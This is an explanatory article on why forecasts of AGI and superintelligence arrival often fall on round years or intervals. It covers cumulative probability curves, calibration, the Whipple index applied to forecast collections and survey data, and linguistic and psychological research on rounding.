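# Round-number dates in superintelligence forecasts and the reliability of expert timelines

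## What an AI timeline forecast says

An AI timeline forecast is a prediction of when some level of artificial intelligence will exist, given as a date, a range of dates or a set of probabilities by year. Company executives make such forecasts in speeches and interviews, AI researchers make them in surveys, and specialist forecasters make them by judgment or with statistical models. Many of the dates are round, such as 2030, 2035, 2050, "in ten years" or "in twenty years", which may suggest that the forecaster picked a number rather than worked one out. Most public forecasts contain less information than they appear to, so it helps to identify what is missing before judging the date.

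Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, told a conference in Riyadh that artificial superintelligence would exist by 2035 and would be 10,000 times smarter than a human brain, according to Republic World's *SoftBank's Son says artificial super intelligence to exist by 2035*. This forecast gives a deadline but no probability, so Son may have meant an even chance or near certainty. He may also have had 2034 in mind or thought 2028 just as likely. The event itself is unclear too, because nobody has a scale for measuring whether a machine is 10,000 times smarter than a brain.

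Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, gave his forecast in days. In a September 2024 blog post, he wrote, "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*). He added that "it may take longer", a qualification that Fox Business' *Open AI CEO says AI 'superintelligence' is coming sooner than you think* includes. Counting from the post, 2,000 days end in March 2030, 3,000 in December 2032 and 5,000 in June 2038. "Possible" fits a 5% chance as well as a 60% chance, so hardly any outcome could count against the forecast.

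Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, came closer to a full forecast in mid-2026. He put artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI across the board, at "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year". This gives a range, but not the probability that the true date falls within it. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, compared this with Hassabis's January 2026 answer of "5 to 10 years", which means 2031 to 2036, and treated the two as rival forecasts. In October 2026, 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) reported his forecast as 2028 or perhaps 2029, and Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reported it as two to three years. Both outlets describe a revision, probably correctly. But without probabilities nobody can say how far his view moved, because the same belief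 can produce an early or a late date, depending on which part of it the speaker reports.

Headline writers sometimes remove the hedges from a forecast. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* quotes a newspaper interview from late 2025, in which Altman said he would be "very surprised" if, by 2030, there were no models able to do "things that we ourselves cannot do". That is a weaker claim than the title's, which is about human intelligence in general, since even a pocket calculator can do some things that people cannot. The title also omits Altman's "very surprised", which gave at least a rough indication of probability.

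### The levels of AI that forecasters date

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all intellectual work, but speakers set their own thresholds for it. Son's is very high, a factor of 10,000, which he repeated to shareholders in June 2026, according to Mint's *'I have become greedier': SoftBank's Masayoshi Son bins AI bubble*. Altman told his interviewer that AI able to make scientific discoveries beyond unaided humans would start to feel like superintelligence, and he thought this plausible within "another couple of years". His threshold is much lower than Son's, so his date can be earlier even if they agree about the pace of progress. Others give no date. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", according to News' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026). His post mentions the "next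 year" only as the period in which he thinks human decisions will matter most.

AGI has no agreed definition either. Hassabis requires all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, including the ability to come up with a theory of physics on the level of general relativity or a new genre of art. He also requires physical skill. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, require only that systems perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. An AI could meet the RAND definition years before it met Hassabis's. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement over dates to such differences in definition, but add that people who share definitions, training and data still reach very different conclusions. They had language models draft most of the study's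 text and then checked it themselves.

Surveys need firmer wording. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the largest survey in a series by the research group AI Impacts, with 2,778 researchers answering in the autumn of 2023. It uses two terms:

- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines, without human help, can do every task better than people can and at a lower cost.
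- Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point at which, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

Both definitions concern feasibility, so a society that could automate every job but chose not to would still have reached FAOL. The combined answers give a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116, although the two dates should be close because occupations consist largely of tasks.

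Most survey data on AI timelines concern human-level AI of this kind. Dates for superintelligence are fewer and are often derived from a human-level date. Grace and colleagues, for example, asked how likely AI "vastly better than humans" would be a given time after HLMI, rather than asking for a year. The median answer was 10% for two years after and 60% for thirty years after (the paper's text has twenty years, its table thirty). A straight line between those two points crosses 50% at about 24 years, and adding 24 years to the human-level date of 2047 gives 2071. This estimate is rough because medians do not strictly add and different groups of respondents answered the two questions. Any error in the human-level forecast also carries over to a superintelligence date derived this way.

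### A forecast as a curve

The complete form of a timeline forecast is a cumulative probability curve. For each year *t* it gives *F(t)*, the probability that the event has happened by the end of that year. The curve can only rise or stay level, and it need not reach 100%, because the forecaster may think that the event will never happen. The following example is invented. A forecaster at the end of 2026 holds these beliefs about some level of AI:

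| End of year | Chance that it exists by then | Chance that it arrives in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 10% | 6% |
| 2029 | 18% | 8% |
| 2030 | 27% | 9% |
| 2031 | 35% | 8% |
| 2032 | 41% | 6% |
| 2033 | 46% | 5% |
| 2034 | 50% | 4% |
| 2044 | 75% | 2.5% |
| 2059 | 90% | 1% |

Each year from 2035 to 2044 has a 2.5% probability, and each year from 2045 to 2059 has a 1% probability. The remaining 10% covers all later years and the possibility that the event never happens.

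The median year, when the curve reaches 50%, is 2034. The curve reaches 10% in 2028 and 90% in 2059. The most likely single year, or mode, is 2030. It falls four years before the median because the forecast has a long tail of later years, which are individually less likely but together hold half of the probability. The forecaster can therefore truthfully name 2030 as the most likely year and 2034 as the even-odds year, while giving only a 27% chance of arrival by 2030. The forecast has no average year because "never" has no date to include in an average.

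Real forecasts have the same lopsided shape. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, collected forecasts from around 2022 and listed their 10%, median and 90% years. For Samotsvety, a team with strong results in forecasting contests, these were 2024, 2043 and 2104. The median is 19 years after the 10% year, and the 90% year is 61 years after the median. The passing of 2024 without AGI is only weak evidence against the team's forecast, which gave a 90% chance of a later date. The explicit mathematical models in the collection had even wider ranges. Epoch AI's weighted average of them had a 10% year of 2032, a median of 2089 and a 90% year of 3022, a range that the median alone does not show.

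Few people can draw a whole curve from memory, so researchers usually ask for a few points and fill in the rest. Grace and colleagues took three pairs of year and probability from each respondent and fitted a gamma distribution, a family of smooth curves often used to model waiting times. A fitted curve can imply probabilities that the forecaster never stated. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropy executive who has written at length on AI timelines, gave transformative AI a probability of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted a curve to only the two later points and got a probability of 24% by 2030, a year for which Karnofsky had given no figure. Epoch AI warned that the extrapolation would miss important aspects of his view.

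### Round years and round intervals

A round year is a calendar year ending in 0 or 5. A round interval is a waiting time that is a multiple of five years, and it usually doesn't end in a round year. For example, "in twenty years", said in 2026, gives 2046. Hassabis's "5 to 10 years" of January 2026 uses two round intervals and runs from 2031 to 2036. Pressman (2017), in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*, reported Son's forecast of "within three decades", which gives 2047. Anyone who looked only for round years would class all of these forecasts as unrounded.

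Sometimes a forecaster gives both an interval and a calendar year, and the two do not quite agree. Karnofsky wrote "within 15 years (by 2036)", so he was counting from 2021. He also wrote "within 40 years (by 2060)", but forty years from 2021 is 2061. Journalists also convert between the two forms. After Son gave a speech in Tokyo on 21 June 2024, *AI 10,000-times smarter than humans will be here in a decade* (Robson, 2024) reported a round interval ending in 2034, while AI News reported the round year 2035. A researcher counting round dates would therefore classify the speech differently depending on which report they used. In a year ending in 0 or 5, the two forms coincide. "In ten years", said in 2025, means 2035, so the date alone does not show whether the speaker was thinking of an interval or a calendar year.

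### Grain, accuracy and calibration

The grain of a forecast is the smallest step in which it is stated. "In the 2030s" has a grain of a decade, and "March 2031" has a grain of a month. The grain can be larger than the unit. Altman counted in thousands of days, so his grain is nearly three years. Grain also differs from spread. A forecaster can state dates to the exact year and still be very unsure, for example by giving a 10% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2059.

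Accuracy is how close a forecast is to what happens. A forecast of 2030 for something that arrives in 2031 is off by one year. Calibration is how well a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives 70% to each of a hundred events is well calibrated at 70% if about seventy of them happen.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

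Suppose one forecaster gives ten AI milestones a 70% chance each of arriving by 2030, and seven arrive. The dates are coarse, but the calibration is perfect and the Brier score is 0.21. A second forecaster gives ten milestones a 95% chance each of arriving by a particular day in March 2029, and four arrive. These dates are precise to the day, but the score is 0.54. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% throughout would have scored 0.25.

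Rounding can also worsen a forecast's expected Brier score. If the real chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Only the second term depends on *q*. Suppose the beliefs of the invented forecaster in the table are correct. Rounding the median from 2034 to 2035 means stating a 50% chance by 2035 when the real chance is 52.5%, which adds 0.0006 to the expected score. Rounding the 10% point from 2028 to 2030 means stating a 10% chance by 2030 when the real chance is 27%, which adds 0.029, about 46 times as much. Rounding therefore matters very little for distant years, where the curve is flat, but it can discard real information about the next few years.

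None of these measures can directly show whether superintelligence forecasts are reliable, because superintelligence will arrive once or not at all, and calibration can only be measured over many forecasts with known outcomes. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. With no track record to consult, readers have to judge a forecast by its form, and a round date is the feature that stands out.

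A round date alone does not show why a forecaster chose it, and the possible reasons reflect very differently on the forecaster. Someone who names 2035 may have rounded off a more exact belief or taken the year from the wording of a survey question. They may always say advanced AI is ten years away, whatever the year they are asked, or they may be so uncertain that naming 2034 instead would suggest knowledge they do not have.

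## How often AI forecasts fall on round numbers

One year in five ends in 0 or 5, so a forecaster with no preference for round numbers would still name a round year about 20% of the time. The same holds for round intervals, since every fifth whole number is a multiple of five. A single forecast of 2035 is therefore very little evidence that the forecaster prefers round numbers. Heaping can be seen only in a collection of forecasts, when clearly more than a fifth of them are round.

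### The Whipple index

Demographers have the same problem with ages, because some people who are 39 or 41 tell the census that they are 40. The Whipple index measures how strong this preference is. It covers the ages from 23 to 62, a span of forty ages of which eight, or exactly a fifth, end in 0 or 5. The formula, as written out in *Quality of reported ages*, comes to this:

*W* = 500 × (people reporting 25, 30, 35, … 60) ÷ (people reporting any age from 23 to 62)

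An index of 100 means no heaping, and 500 means everyone gave an age ending in 0 or 5, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Demographic Yearbook 2023*. Values below 100 mean people avoided those ages. The division's *Special Topic Volume 1* lists the quality bands used in earlier yearbooks, which run from "highly accurate data" (under 105) to "very rough data" (175 or more).

The index can be applied to forecasts by using years instead of ages. Suppose that twenty forecasters each name a year between 2028 and 2047, a span that includes four round years. Six name a year ending in 0 and four name a year ending in 5. Half of the answers are round, so the index is 500 × 10/20 = 250. If the forecasters had no preference for any year, about four answers would be round, and the chance of ten or more would be roughly 1 in 400. Demographers also calculate the index separately for each digit,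 with a tenth as the baseline. Here that gives 300 for years ending in 0 and 200 for years ending in 5, so these forecasters favor years ending in 0 more than years ending in 5.

The percentage of forecasters who round can be calculated from the index. If a share *r* of forecasters always round and the rest land on a round year by accident a fifth of the time, the total share of round answers is *r* + 0.2(1 − *r*), which makes the index 100 + 400*r*. In the example, half of the answers are round and the index is 250, so the share of forecasters who rounded is *r* = (250 − 100)/400 = 37.5%.

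The UN Statistics Division names two kinds of data for which the index is misleading, and both have close counterparts in AI forecasting. The first is data that statisticians have already smoothed, which show no heaps even if the original answers had many. The survey year of 2047 for HLMI is an example, since it comes from fitted and averaged curves. The second is ages calculated from years of birth. Someone who rounds their birth year to 1950 appears in a 1983 census as 33, which looks like an exact age. Similarly, a researcher who said "twenty years" in 2023 appears in a list of calendar years as 2043. A fair count has to be based on the forecaster's own words and treat intervals and years separately.

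### A count of fifteen forecasts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, commissioned a collection of AI predictions that is a natural source for counting how often forecasts fall on round numbers. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) drew on 257 predictions from the 1950s onwards. They treated 95 as timelines for human-level AI, most often 15 to 25 years ahead.

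*AI timeline prediction data* reduces every prediction to a single year, so its dates are unsuitable for measuring how often forecasts fall on round numbers. Armstrong replaced each range with its midpoint, rounded down. Under that rule, a forecast of "five to ten years" made in 2016 becomes 2023, which hides the forecaster's use of round numbers. The rule can also create a round date, since a range of 2027 to 2033 becomes 2030.

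AI Impacts later removed duplicates, survey summaries and some other entries, which left 65 predictions. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives a median of 2030 for the revised collection by Armstrong's method. AI Impacts' own method gives two medians, 2033 for the year until which people called AI unlikely and 2037 for the year from which they called it likely. Whether the typical forecast looks round therefore depends on the method used to interpret the statements. Neither group reported how many of the original statements used round numbers, and there seems to be no published count for AI forecasts in general.

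A small count can at least illustrate the method. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects quotations and assigns each a target year, lists eighteen forecasts made between 1958 and 2017. Three of the quotations contain no deadline: Eliezer Yudkowsky's from 1996, Ray Kurzweil's from 1999 and Andrew Ng's from 2016. These are the other fifteen:

| Forecaster and year | Time stated | Target year assigned |
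|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958 | within ten years | 1968 |
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | within twenty years | 1985 |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | within the twentieth century | 2000 |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | within a generation | 1997 |
| Marvin Minsky, 1970 | three to eight years | 1978 |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | by around 2010 | 2010 |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | within thirty years | 2023 |
| Nick Bostrom, 1998 | within the first third of the next century | 2033 |
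| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2001 | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | 2010 |
| Jeff Hawkins, 2005 | probably no more than fifteen years | 2020 |
| Vinod Khosla, 2012 | within the next decade | 2022 |
| Chris Urmson, 2015 | four and a half years | 2020 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | within five years | 2021 |
| Mark Zuckerberg, 2016 | five to ten years | 2026 |
| Masayoshi Son, 2017 | thirty years (and one year for IQ tests) | 2018 |

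Ten of the fifteen forecasts give a waiting time in years, counting Khosla's decade as ten years and using Son's thirty years for the singularity rather than his one year for IQ tests. Eight of the ten are multiples of five, which gives an index of 400. If forecasters had no preference for multiples of five, a result this high or higher would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving program, is one of the two exceptions. He based his four and a half years on when his 11-year-old son would be old enough to drive, at 16.

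The target years in the last column give much weaker evidence of rounding. Six of the fifteen are round, twice the number expected by chance (an index of 200), and chance alone would produce six or more about 6% of the time. Round intervals can lead to target years that are not round, as with Vinge's thirty years (2023) and Hinton's five (2021), while Urmson's unrounded interval led to a round year, 2020.

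Fifteen forecasts are too few to estimate how common rounding is, and they are not a random sample. The website collects famous forecasts, mostly ones it describes as failures. "Within twenty years" is easier to remember and repeat than "within seventeen years", so round forecasts may be more likely to become famous. Four of the fifteen concern chess, doctors, driving or radiology rather than AI in general. Leaving them out hardly changes the result, since five of the remaining six intervals are round.

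### What researchers typed in the 2023 survey

The 2023 AI Impacts survey avoids the problem of fame because its respondents answered in private. Half of them got fixed-probabilities questions, in which they were given a probability and estimated the number of years until the event is that likely. They typed their answers into text fields, so they were not limited to a menu of round numbers. Adamczewski (2024) tabulated the raw answers, before any curve fitting, in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* In the table, the 15th and 85th percentiles are the answers that 15% and 85% of respondents matched or went below.

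| Event and probability | 15th percentile (years) | Median (years) | 85th percentile (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| HLMI, 90% chance | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| FAOL, 10% chance | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| FAOL, 90% chance | 35 | 100 | 500 |

Sixteen of these eighteen numbers are multiples of five, and the exceptions are 2 and 7. Adamczewski also calculated means, but they are useless as a summary. The mean wait for a 90% chance of HLMI is about 457,000 years because a few answers are extremely large.

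The figure of 16 out of 18 does not amount to a Whipple index of 444, because the index requires the share of all answers that are multiples of five, and a percentile is only the answer at one position when all the answers are put in order. If fifty of 101 respondents type 19, one types 20 and fifty type 21, the median is 20, a round number that only one person chose.

The eighteen percentiles are still good evidence of heaping. If the answers were spread smoothly, each percentile would have roughly a one-in-five chance of being a multiple of five, so we would expect three or four round values rather than sixteen. The percentiles are not independent, since each respondent gave three numbers for the same event and probably rounded them all in the same way, but the excess is still very large. Heaping easily explains it. If many people answer 20, their answers take up a long stretch of the sorted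 list, and a percentile is likely to fall inside it. The survey answers almost certainly contain large heaps, though we cannot tell from the table whether half or nine tenths of respondents used round numbers.

These answers cluster on round numbers of years from the survey date. Counted from 2023, the median answers for HLMI fall in 2028, 2043 and 2073, none of which is a round year. Alexander Kruel, who interviewed 37 experts on AI and related subjects from 2011, instead asked by what year they expected human-level AI. The median answers in AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* are 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* lists similar medians from two other small surveys. Participants at a 2009 conference on AGI gave 2020, 2040 and 2075, and a 2011 survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute found 2028, 2050 and 2150. Eight of these nine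 medians are round years. The results probably differ because people round in whatever unit the question asks for, although the surveys also differ in size, date and participants.

Later calculations can hide the rounding. Adamczewski combined the 2023 answers about tasks and occupations and found a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He told readers they could change these years to 2050 and 2100 "without losing anything of value". This is sensible because the final digits of 2048 and 2103 result from calculations on answers such as 5, 20 and 50.

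### Forecasters who avoid round dates

Some forecasts name unrounded years. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, has long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that people talking to it could not tell it from a human. Armstrong and Sotala cited this as an example of a prediction that needs no interpretation. *Timeline of AI timelines*, a table of past forecasts, also lists predictions he made in 2001 for 2023, 2049 and 2059, and his 1999 book described the computers of 2019. But 2019 and 2029 are exactly twenty and thirty years after 1999, so the 2029 date could have started as a round interval.

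Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is a clearer counterexample. He wrote in 2025 that his forecast "now means a 50% chance of AGI in the next 3 years", according to a collection of predictions by jessicata, a writer on the forum LessWrong. That puts his date at 2028. The word "now" suggests that Legg had kept the same year as it drew closer. Someone who forecast in round intervals would have had to move the date or give up the round number.

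Elon Musk has changed his forecast several times without choosing a round-number year. *Timeline of AI timelines* records that he predicted AGI by 2029 in a May 2022 tweet and said in November 2023 that AI would surpass the smartest human within three years. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure".

OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. This is a target rather than a pure forecast, since OpenAI can assign staff and computers to meet it. Companies also normally plan by the month or quarter, so the specific month is weak evidence that anyone can predict the arrival of such a system that precisely.

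Forecasting models also produce unrounded years. AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published a revised model at the end of 2025 that put superintelligence in 2034. But the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave his own prediction as a round "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. He may have been dating an earlier milestone, and he was not simply rounding the model's answer, since 2034 is closer to 2035 than to 2030.

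### Near dates and distant dates

Some statements from late 2026 put superintelligence too close for a round date. According to the headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), published in November, experts say superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". That makes 2027 an earliest date rather than a median estimate. In October, Hassabis forecast AGI within two to three years, which is also unrounded. No whole number from one to four is a multiple of five, so anyone who expects AGI within four years will give an unrounded interval, however casually they chose it. As more forecasters expect AGI soon, the share of round intervals will fall even if their rounding habits don't change.

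A fair comparison of near and distant forecasts therefore has to consider how precise their dates are. The table below sorts 22 forecasts from 2025, selected from jessicata's collection, by the latest date each forecaster mentioned. They concern AGI, superintelligence or something close to them, such as AI that can do any job done at a computer.

| Latest date mentioned | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 years ahead | Elon Musk (2025 or 2026), Emad Mostaque (by 2026), David Patterson (by the end of 2026), Victor Taelin (2026), David Shapiro (2026 or 2027), Miles Brundage (by the end of 2027) |
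| 3 to 4 years ahead | Shane Legg (3 years), Dario Amodei (2 to 3 years), Andrew Critch (by the end of 2028), Sam Altman (before the US presidential term ends in January 2029), Nikola Jurkovic (by the end of 2029) |
| 5 to 10 years ahead | Demis Hassabis (3 to 5 years), Scott Alexander (5 years), David Krueger (about 5 years), Zvi Mowshowitz (2031), Eli Lifland (July 2034), Daniel Kokotajlo (5 to 10 years), Andrej Karpathy (a decade), Ege Erdil (10 years) |
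| More than 10 years ahead | Liron Shapira (1 to 15 years), Ilya Sutskever (5 to 20 years), Steven Byrnes (5 to 25 years) |

Forecasters distinguish between individual years when they look up to four years ahead. Anthropic was more precise, predicting powerful AI for "late 2026 or early 2027", a window of a few months. From five years onwards, nearly all forecasters use five-year steps. Nine of the eleven forecasts in the last two rows end on a multiple of five. Chance would produce two or three, because only 5 of the 21 whole numbers from 5 to 25 are multiples of five.

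The two exceptions have different explanations. Lifland's July 2034 came from a model in which he set every parameter to his median value. Mowshowitz said he would pick 2031 "if you put a gun to my head", but that he would have no right to be surprised by 2028 or a much longer wait.

jessicata calls the collection a convenience sample and prefers specific predictions about the near future, which are easier to check. That preference may make near forecasts look more exact than they usually are. The 2023 survey has no such bias, and its percentiles follow the same pattern. Below ten years they include 2 and 7 as well as 5. Between 10 and 70 years they are all multiples of five, and from 100 years upwards they are all whole hundreds.

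The four earliest forecasts by individuals in *Timeline of AI timelines* also have round target years, each between 20 and 50 years ahead. They are Alan Turing's from 1950, Simon's and Good's from 1965 and Moravec's from 1988.

The step therefore seems to grow with the distance to the forecast date. A one-year step when the event is five years away and a five-year step when it is twenty-five years away are both a fifth of the wait, so "in twenty-five years" is proportionally no coarser than "in five years".

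## Why people answer in round numbers

People favor round numbers when they report ages, clock times and survey percentages as well as when they forecast AI, so most of the explanation probably has nothing to do with AI. Linguists and economists have studied several causes. Speakers use round numbers for approximate values, people round more when they know less, and the gaps between the numbers people use widen as the quantity grows. Forecasters may also name a year because others already have. More than one cause can affect a single answer, but each should produce a pattern that the others do not.

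### Round numbers as approximations

A road sign near Zurich airport gives the distance to the next stop sign as 103 meters. Visitors find this ridiculously precise, though nobody would remark on 100 meters. The linguist Manfred Krifka explains the difference in *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words*, assuming only that speakers are truthful and prefer short expressions. A speaker who means "roughly thirty-eight" could say "forty", which takes less effort and means almost the same thing. A listener who hears "thirty-eight" therefore concludes that the speaker means exactly 38.

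"Forty" could be exact or approximate, but the approximate reading is more likely to be right. If every whole number from 1 to 100 is equally likely beforehand, exactly 40 has a probability of 1%, while the values from 36 to 44 together have 9%. The same applies to dates. A forecaster who only meant "around then" could have said "2040" instead of "2038", so listeners assume they had a reason for choosing 2038.

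Short wording is only part of the explanation. "Forty-five minutes" is longer than "forty minutes" but sounds less exact, because people divide hours into quarters. Krifka therefore proposes that speakers choose a scale with coarse or fine steps and report the nearest point on it. For calendar years, the obvious scales have steps of ten years, five years and one year. On the five-year scale, 2035 covers 2033 to 2037 and 2040 covers 2038 to 2042. But 2040 is also a point on the ten-year scale, where it covers roughly 2035 to 2045. If a listener thinks the five-year and ten-year scales are equally likely, Krifka's method makes the ten-year reading of "2040" twice as probable as the five-year reading, because it covers twice as many years. A forecast of 2040 is therefore vaguer than a forecast of 2035.

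Some multiples of five are also rounder than others. Jansen and Pollmann (2001), in *On round numbers*, measured how often numbers occur in approximations in Dutch, English, German and French texts. They found that the roundest numbers are simple multiples of ten, two or five (or of those numbers with zeros added), and attributed this to people's preference for the base of the number system and for doubling and halving. Twenty meets all three criteria, as 2 × 10, 1 × 20 and 4 × 5, but 35 meets only one, as 7 × 5. This preference should therefore lead more forecasters to answer "twenty years" than "thirty-five years".

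If the word for a number affects how often people use it, speakers of different languages should favor different numbers. Krifka compared number words on Norwegian and Danish web pages in March 2005. The Norwegian word for 50 appeared 81,200 times, against 39,200 for 40 and 19,400 for 60. Danish forms several of its tens from twenties, and its word for 50 is short for "half-third times twenty". It appeared 15,500 times, against 26,800 for 40 and 36,400 for 60. Web counts are crude, but uncertainty is an unlikely explanation for the difference, because Danes are presumably as certain about quantities near 50 as Norwegians are.

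Listeners may treat round numbers as approximate less often than Krifka's theory implies. In *Don't overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*, Katzir and Ariel (2026) showed American participants sentences such as "There are 30 marbles in the red bowl" and asked whether a second sentence was true according to the speaker. In one experiment, with 236 participants, the second sentence gave a range of three either side of the number. In another, with 234, it used "close to" the number.

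| Speaker's words | Accepted "27–33 marbles" | Accepted "close to 30 marbles" |
|---|---|---|
| "about 30 marbles" | 86% | 87% |
| "30 marbles" | 10% | 37% |
| "exactly 30 marbles" | 6% | 21% |

The percentages combine round numbers with numbers such as 32. Katzir and Ariel found no reliable sign that people interpreted the round ones less exactly when the speaker gave the number alone. But people know that speakers round. In a separate experiment, 420 participants accepted "30" as a reasonable description of 33 objects more readily than "32" as a description of 35.

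"About 2040" therefore clearly reports a range, but readers may take "2040" as an exact year even if the forecaster meant a range. It is uncertain how far the marble results apply to forecasts, because anyone can count marbles, whereas readers know that nobody can look up the year superintelligence will arrive. Katzir and Ariel also deliberately left out context that might have suggested an approximation.

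If people round out of linguistic convention rather than uncertainty, they should do so even when they know the exact number, and more for some audiences than for others. Katzir and Ariel describe an earlier study in which participants knew the precise time of a car accident but rounded it more often when talking to a neighbor than in a police statement. By the same logic, a forecaster should give rounder dates in a television interview than in a technical report, even if their beliefs haven't changed.

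### Rounding and uncertainty

If uncertainty causes rounding, people who know less should round more than better-informed people answering the same question in the same setting. Ruud, Schunk and Winter (2014) tested this in a laboratory in *Uncertainty Causes Rounding*. They varied the difficulty of a color-detection task to change how certain participants were, and found that participants rounded more when they were less certain. Because the experimenters controlled the difficulty, this is evidence that uncertainty causes rounding. However, participants were judging something they could see, not making a prediction. Dovern (2026) has registered a trial to test the effect on forecasts, *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys*. He plans to change people's uncertainty by giving them information about US inflation and then measure how much they round their inflation forecasts.

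Survey evidence covers real predictions but cannot establish the cause of rounding as firmly. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, Manski and Molinari (2010) studied the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey that asks older Americans for the percent chance of various future events. They found strong evidence of rounding, with some respondents rounding much more than others. They proposed inferring each person's rounding habit from all of that person's answers, then replacing each answer with a range. For example, someone who answers 37 and 62 to other questions probably rounds to the nearest percentage point, so their 50 means about 50. If someone only ever answers 0, 50 or 100, their 50 could mean anything from 25 to 75.

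A reader could treat AI forecasters the same way. A forecaster who has previously named 2031, 2034 and 2038 for various milestones probably means 2040 when they say "2040", while one who has named only 2030, 2035 and 2050 probably means a range of several years.

Some of this rounding is personal habit. In *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022) studied responses to the same survey from 2002 to 2014 and found that people's rounding patterns were fairly stable. About half of the respondents gave finer answers near 0% and 100% than in the middle of the scale, and only about 5% did the opposite. A forecaster who gives a 3% chance of AGI by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2040 may therefore have thought about the 3% more precisely than the 50%. Rounding also varied between questions about health, personal finances and the economy, so habit cannot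 explain all of it.

In 2017, the economist Carola Binder used rounding to measure uncertainty in household inflation forecasts. *Rounding behaviour of professional macro-forecasters* (Clements, 2021) describes her model, which assumes that highly uncertain households give round answers and less uncertain ones answer to the nearest whole number. An answer of 7% must come from a less uncertain household, but 5% could come from either type. The model estimates how many households are of each type from the number of extra answers at round numbers. Suppose that 25 households answer 5%, and a smooth curve through the neighboring answers suggests that only 8 would have done so without rounding. The model then counts the other 17 as highly uncertain, though it cannot identify which households they are.

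Binder's method assumes that people round because they are uncertain, so it would overestimate uncertainty if people rounded for convenience. The assumption may also hold only for some groups, since Clements found little connection between rounding and uncertainty among professional economic forecasters.

Dovern and Glas (2025), in *Uncertainty and rounding in expectation surveys*, asked German households why they rounded. In July 2024, respondents to the German central bank's survey divided 100% among possible ranges of inflation over the next year. Of 2,972 households, 92% used only multiples of five. Among the 2,174 that gave a main reason for rounding, 41% said the round numbers were their actual expectations, 24% said they wanted to simplify their answer, and only 14% cited uncertainty.

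People may not know why they round, or may justify a careless answer by calling it their real belief. But Dovern and Glas also measured each household's uncertainty by how widely it spread its probabilities. In line with Binder's assumption, households whose single best forecast of inflation was a multiple of five had a standard deviation 0.92 percentage points higher than similar households, a large difference given an average of 1.64. Yet households that said they rounded because they were uncertain were no more uncertain than the other rounders. Rounding is therefore related to uncertainty across a large group but is a poor guide to how uncertain one person is.

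The answers to the 2023 AI Impacts survey are consistent with the idea that people round more when they are uncertain, but do not prove it. In Adamczewski's table, the only two percentiles that are not round are for HLMI, and all nine for full automation of labor are round. Researchers may be less sure about full automation, but they also expect it much later, and people can round more just because a date is further away.

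### Steps that grow with distance

A total solar eclipse will cross the United States on 12 August 2045. In 2026, someone who knows the date might still say it is "about twenty years away", though they would never round an eclipse two years away to "about five". Uncertainty cannot explain the rounding, since astronomers know the eclipse's timing to the second.

Proportional precision means that people distinguish quantities by their ratio rather than by the difference between them. Krifka expresses this as a level of approximation. At a level of one tenth, "ten" covers 9 to 11 and "one hundred" covers 90 to 110. He relates this to the Weber–Fechner law, a finding in psychology that the smallest difference people notice grows with the size of what they are comparing. *Rounding and magnitude* reports that, across all the numbers in two large collections of English text, speakers and writers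 preferred round numbers more strongly when the numbers were larger.

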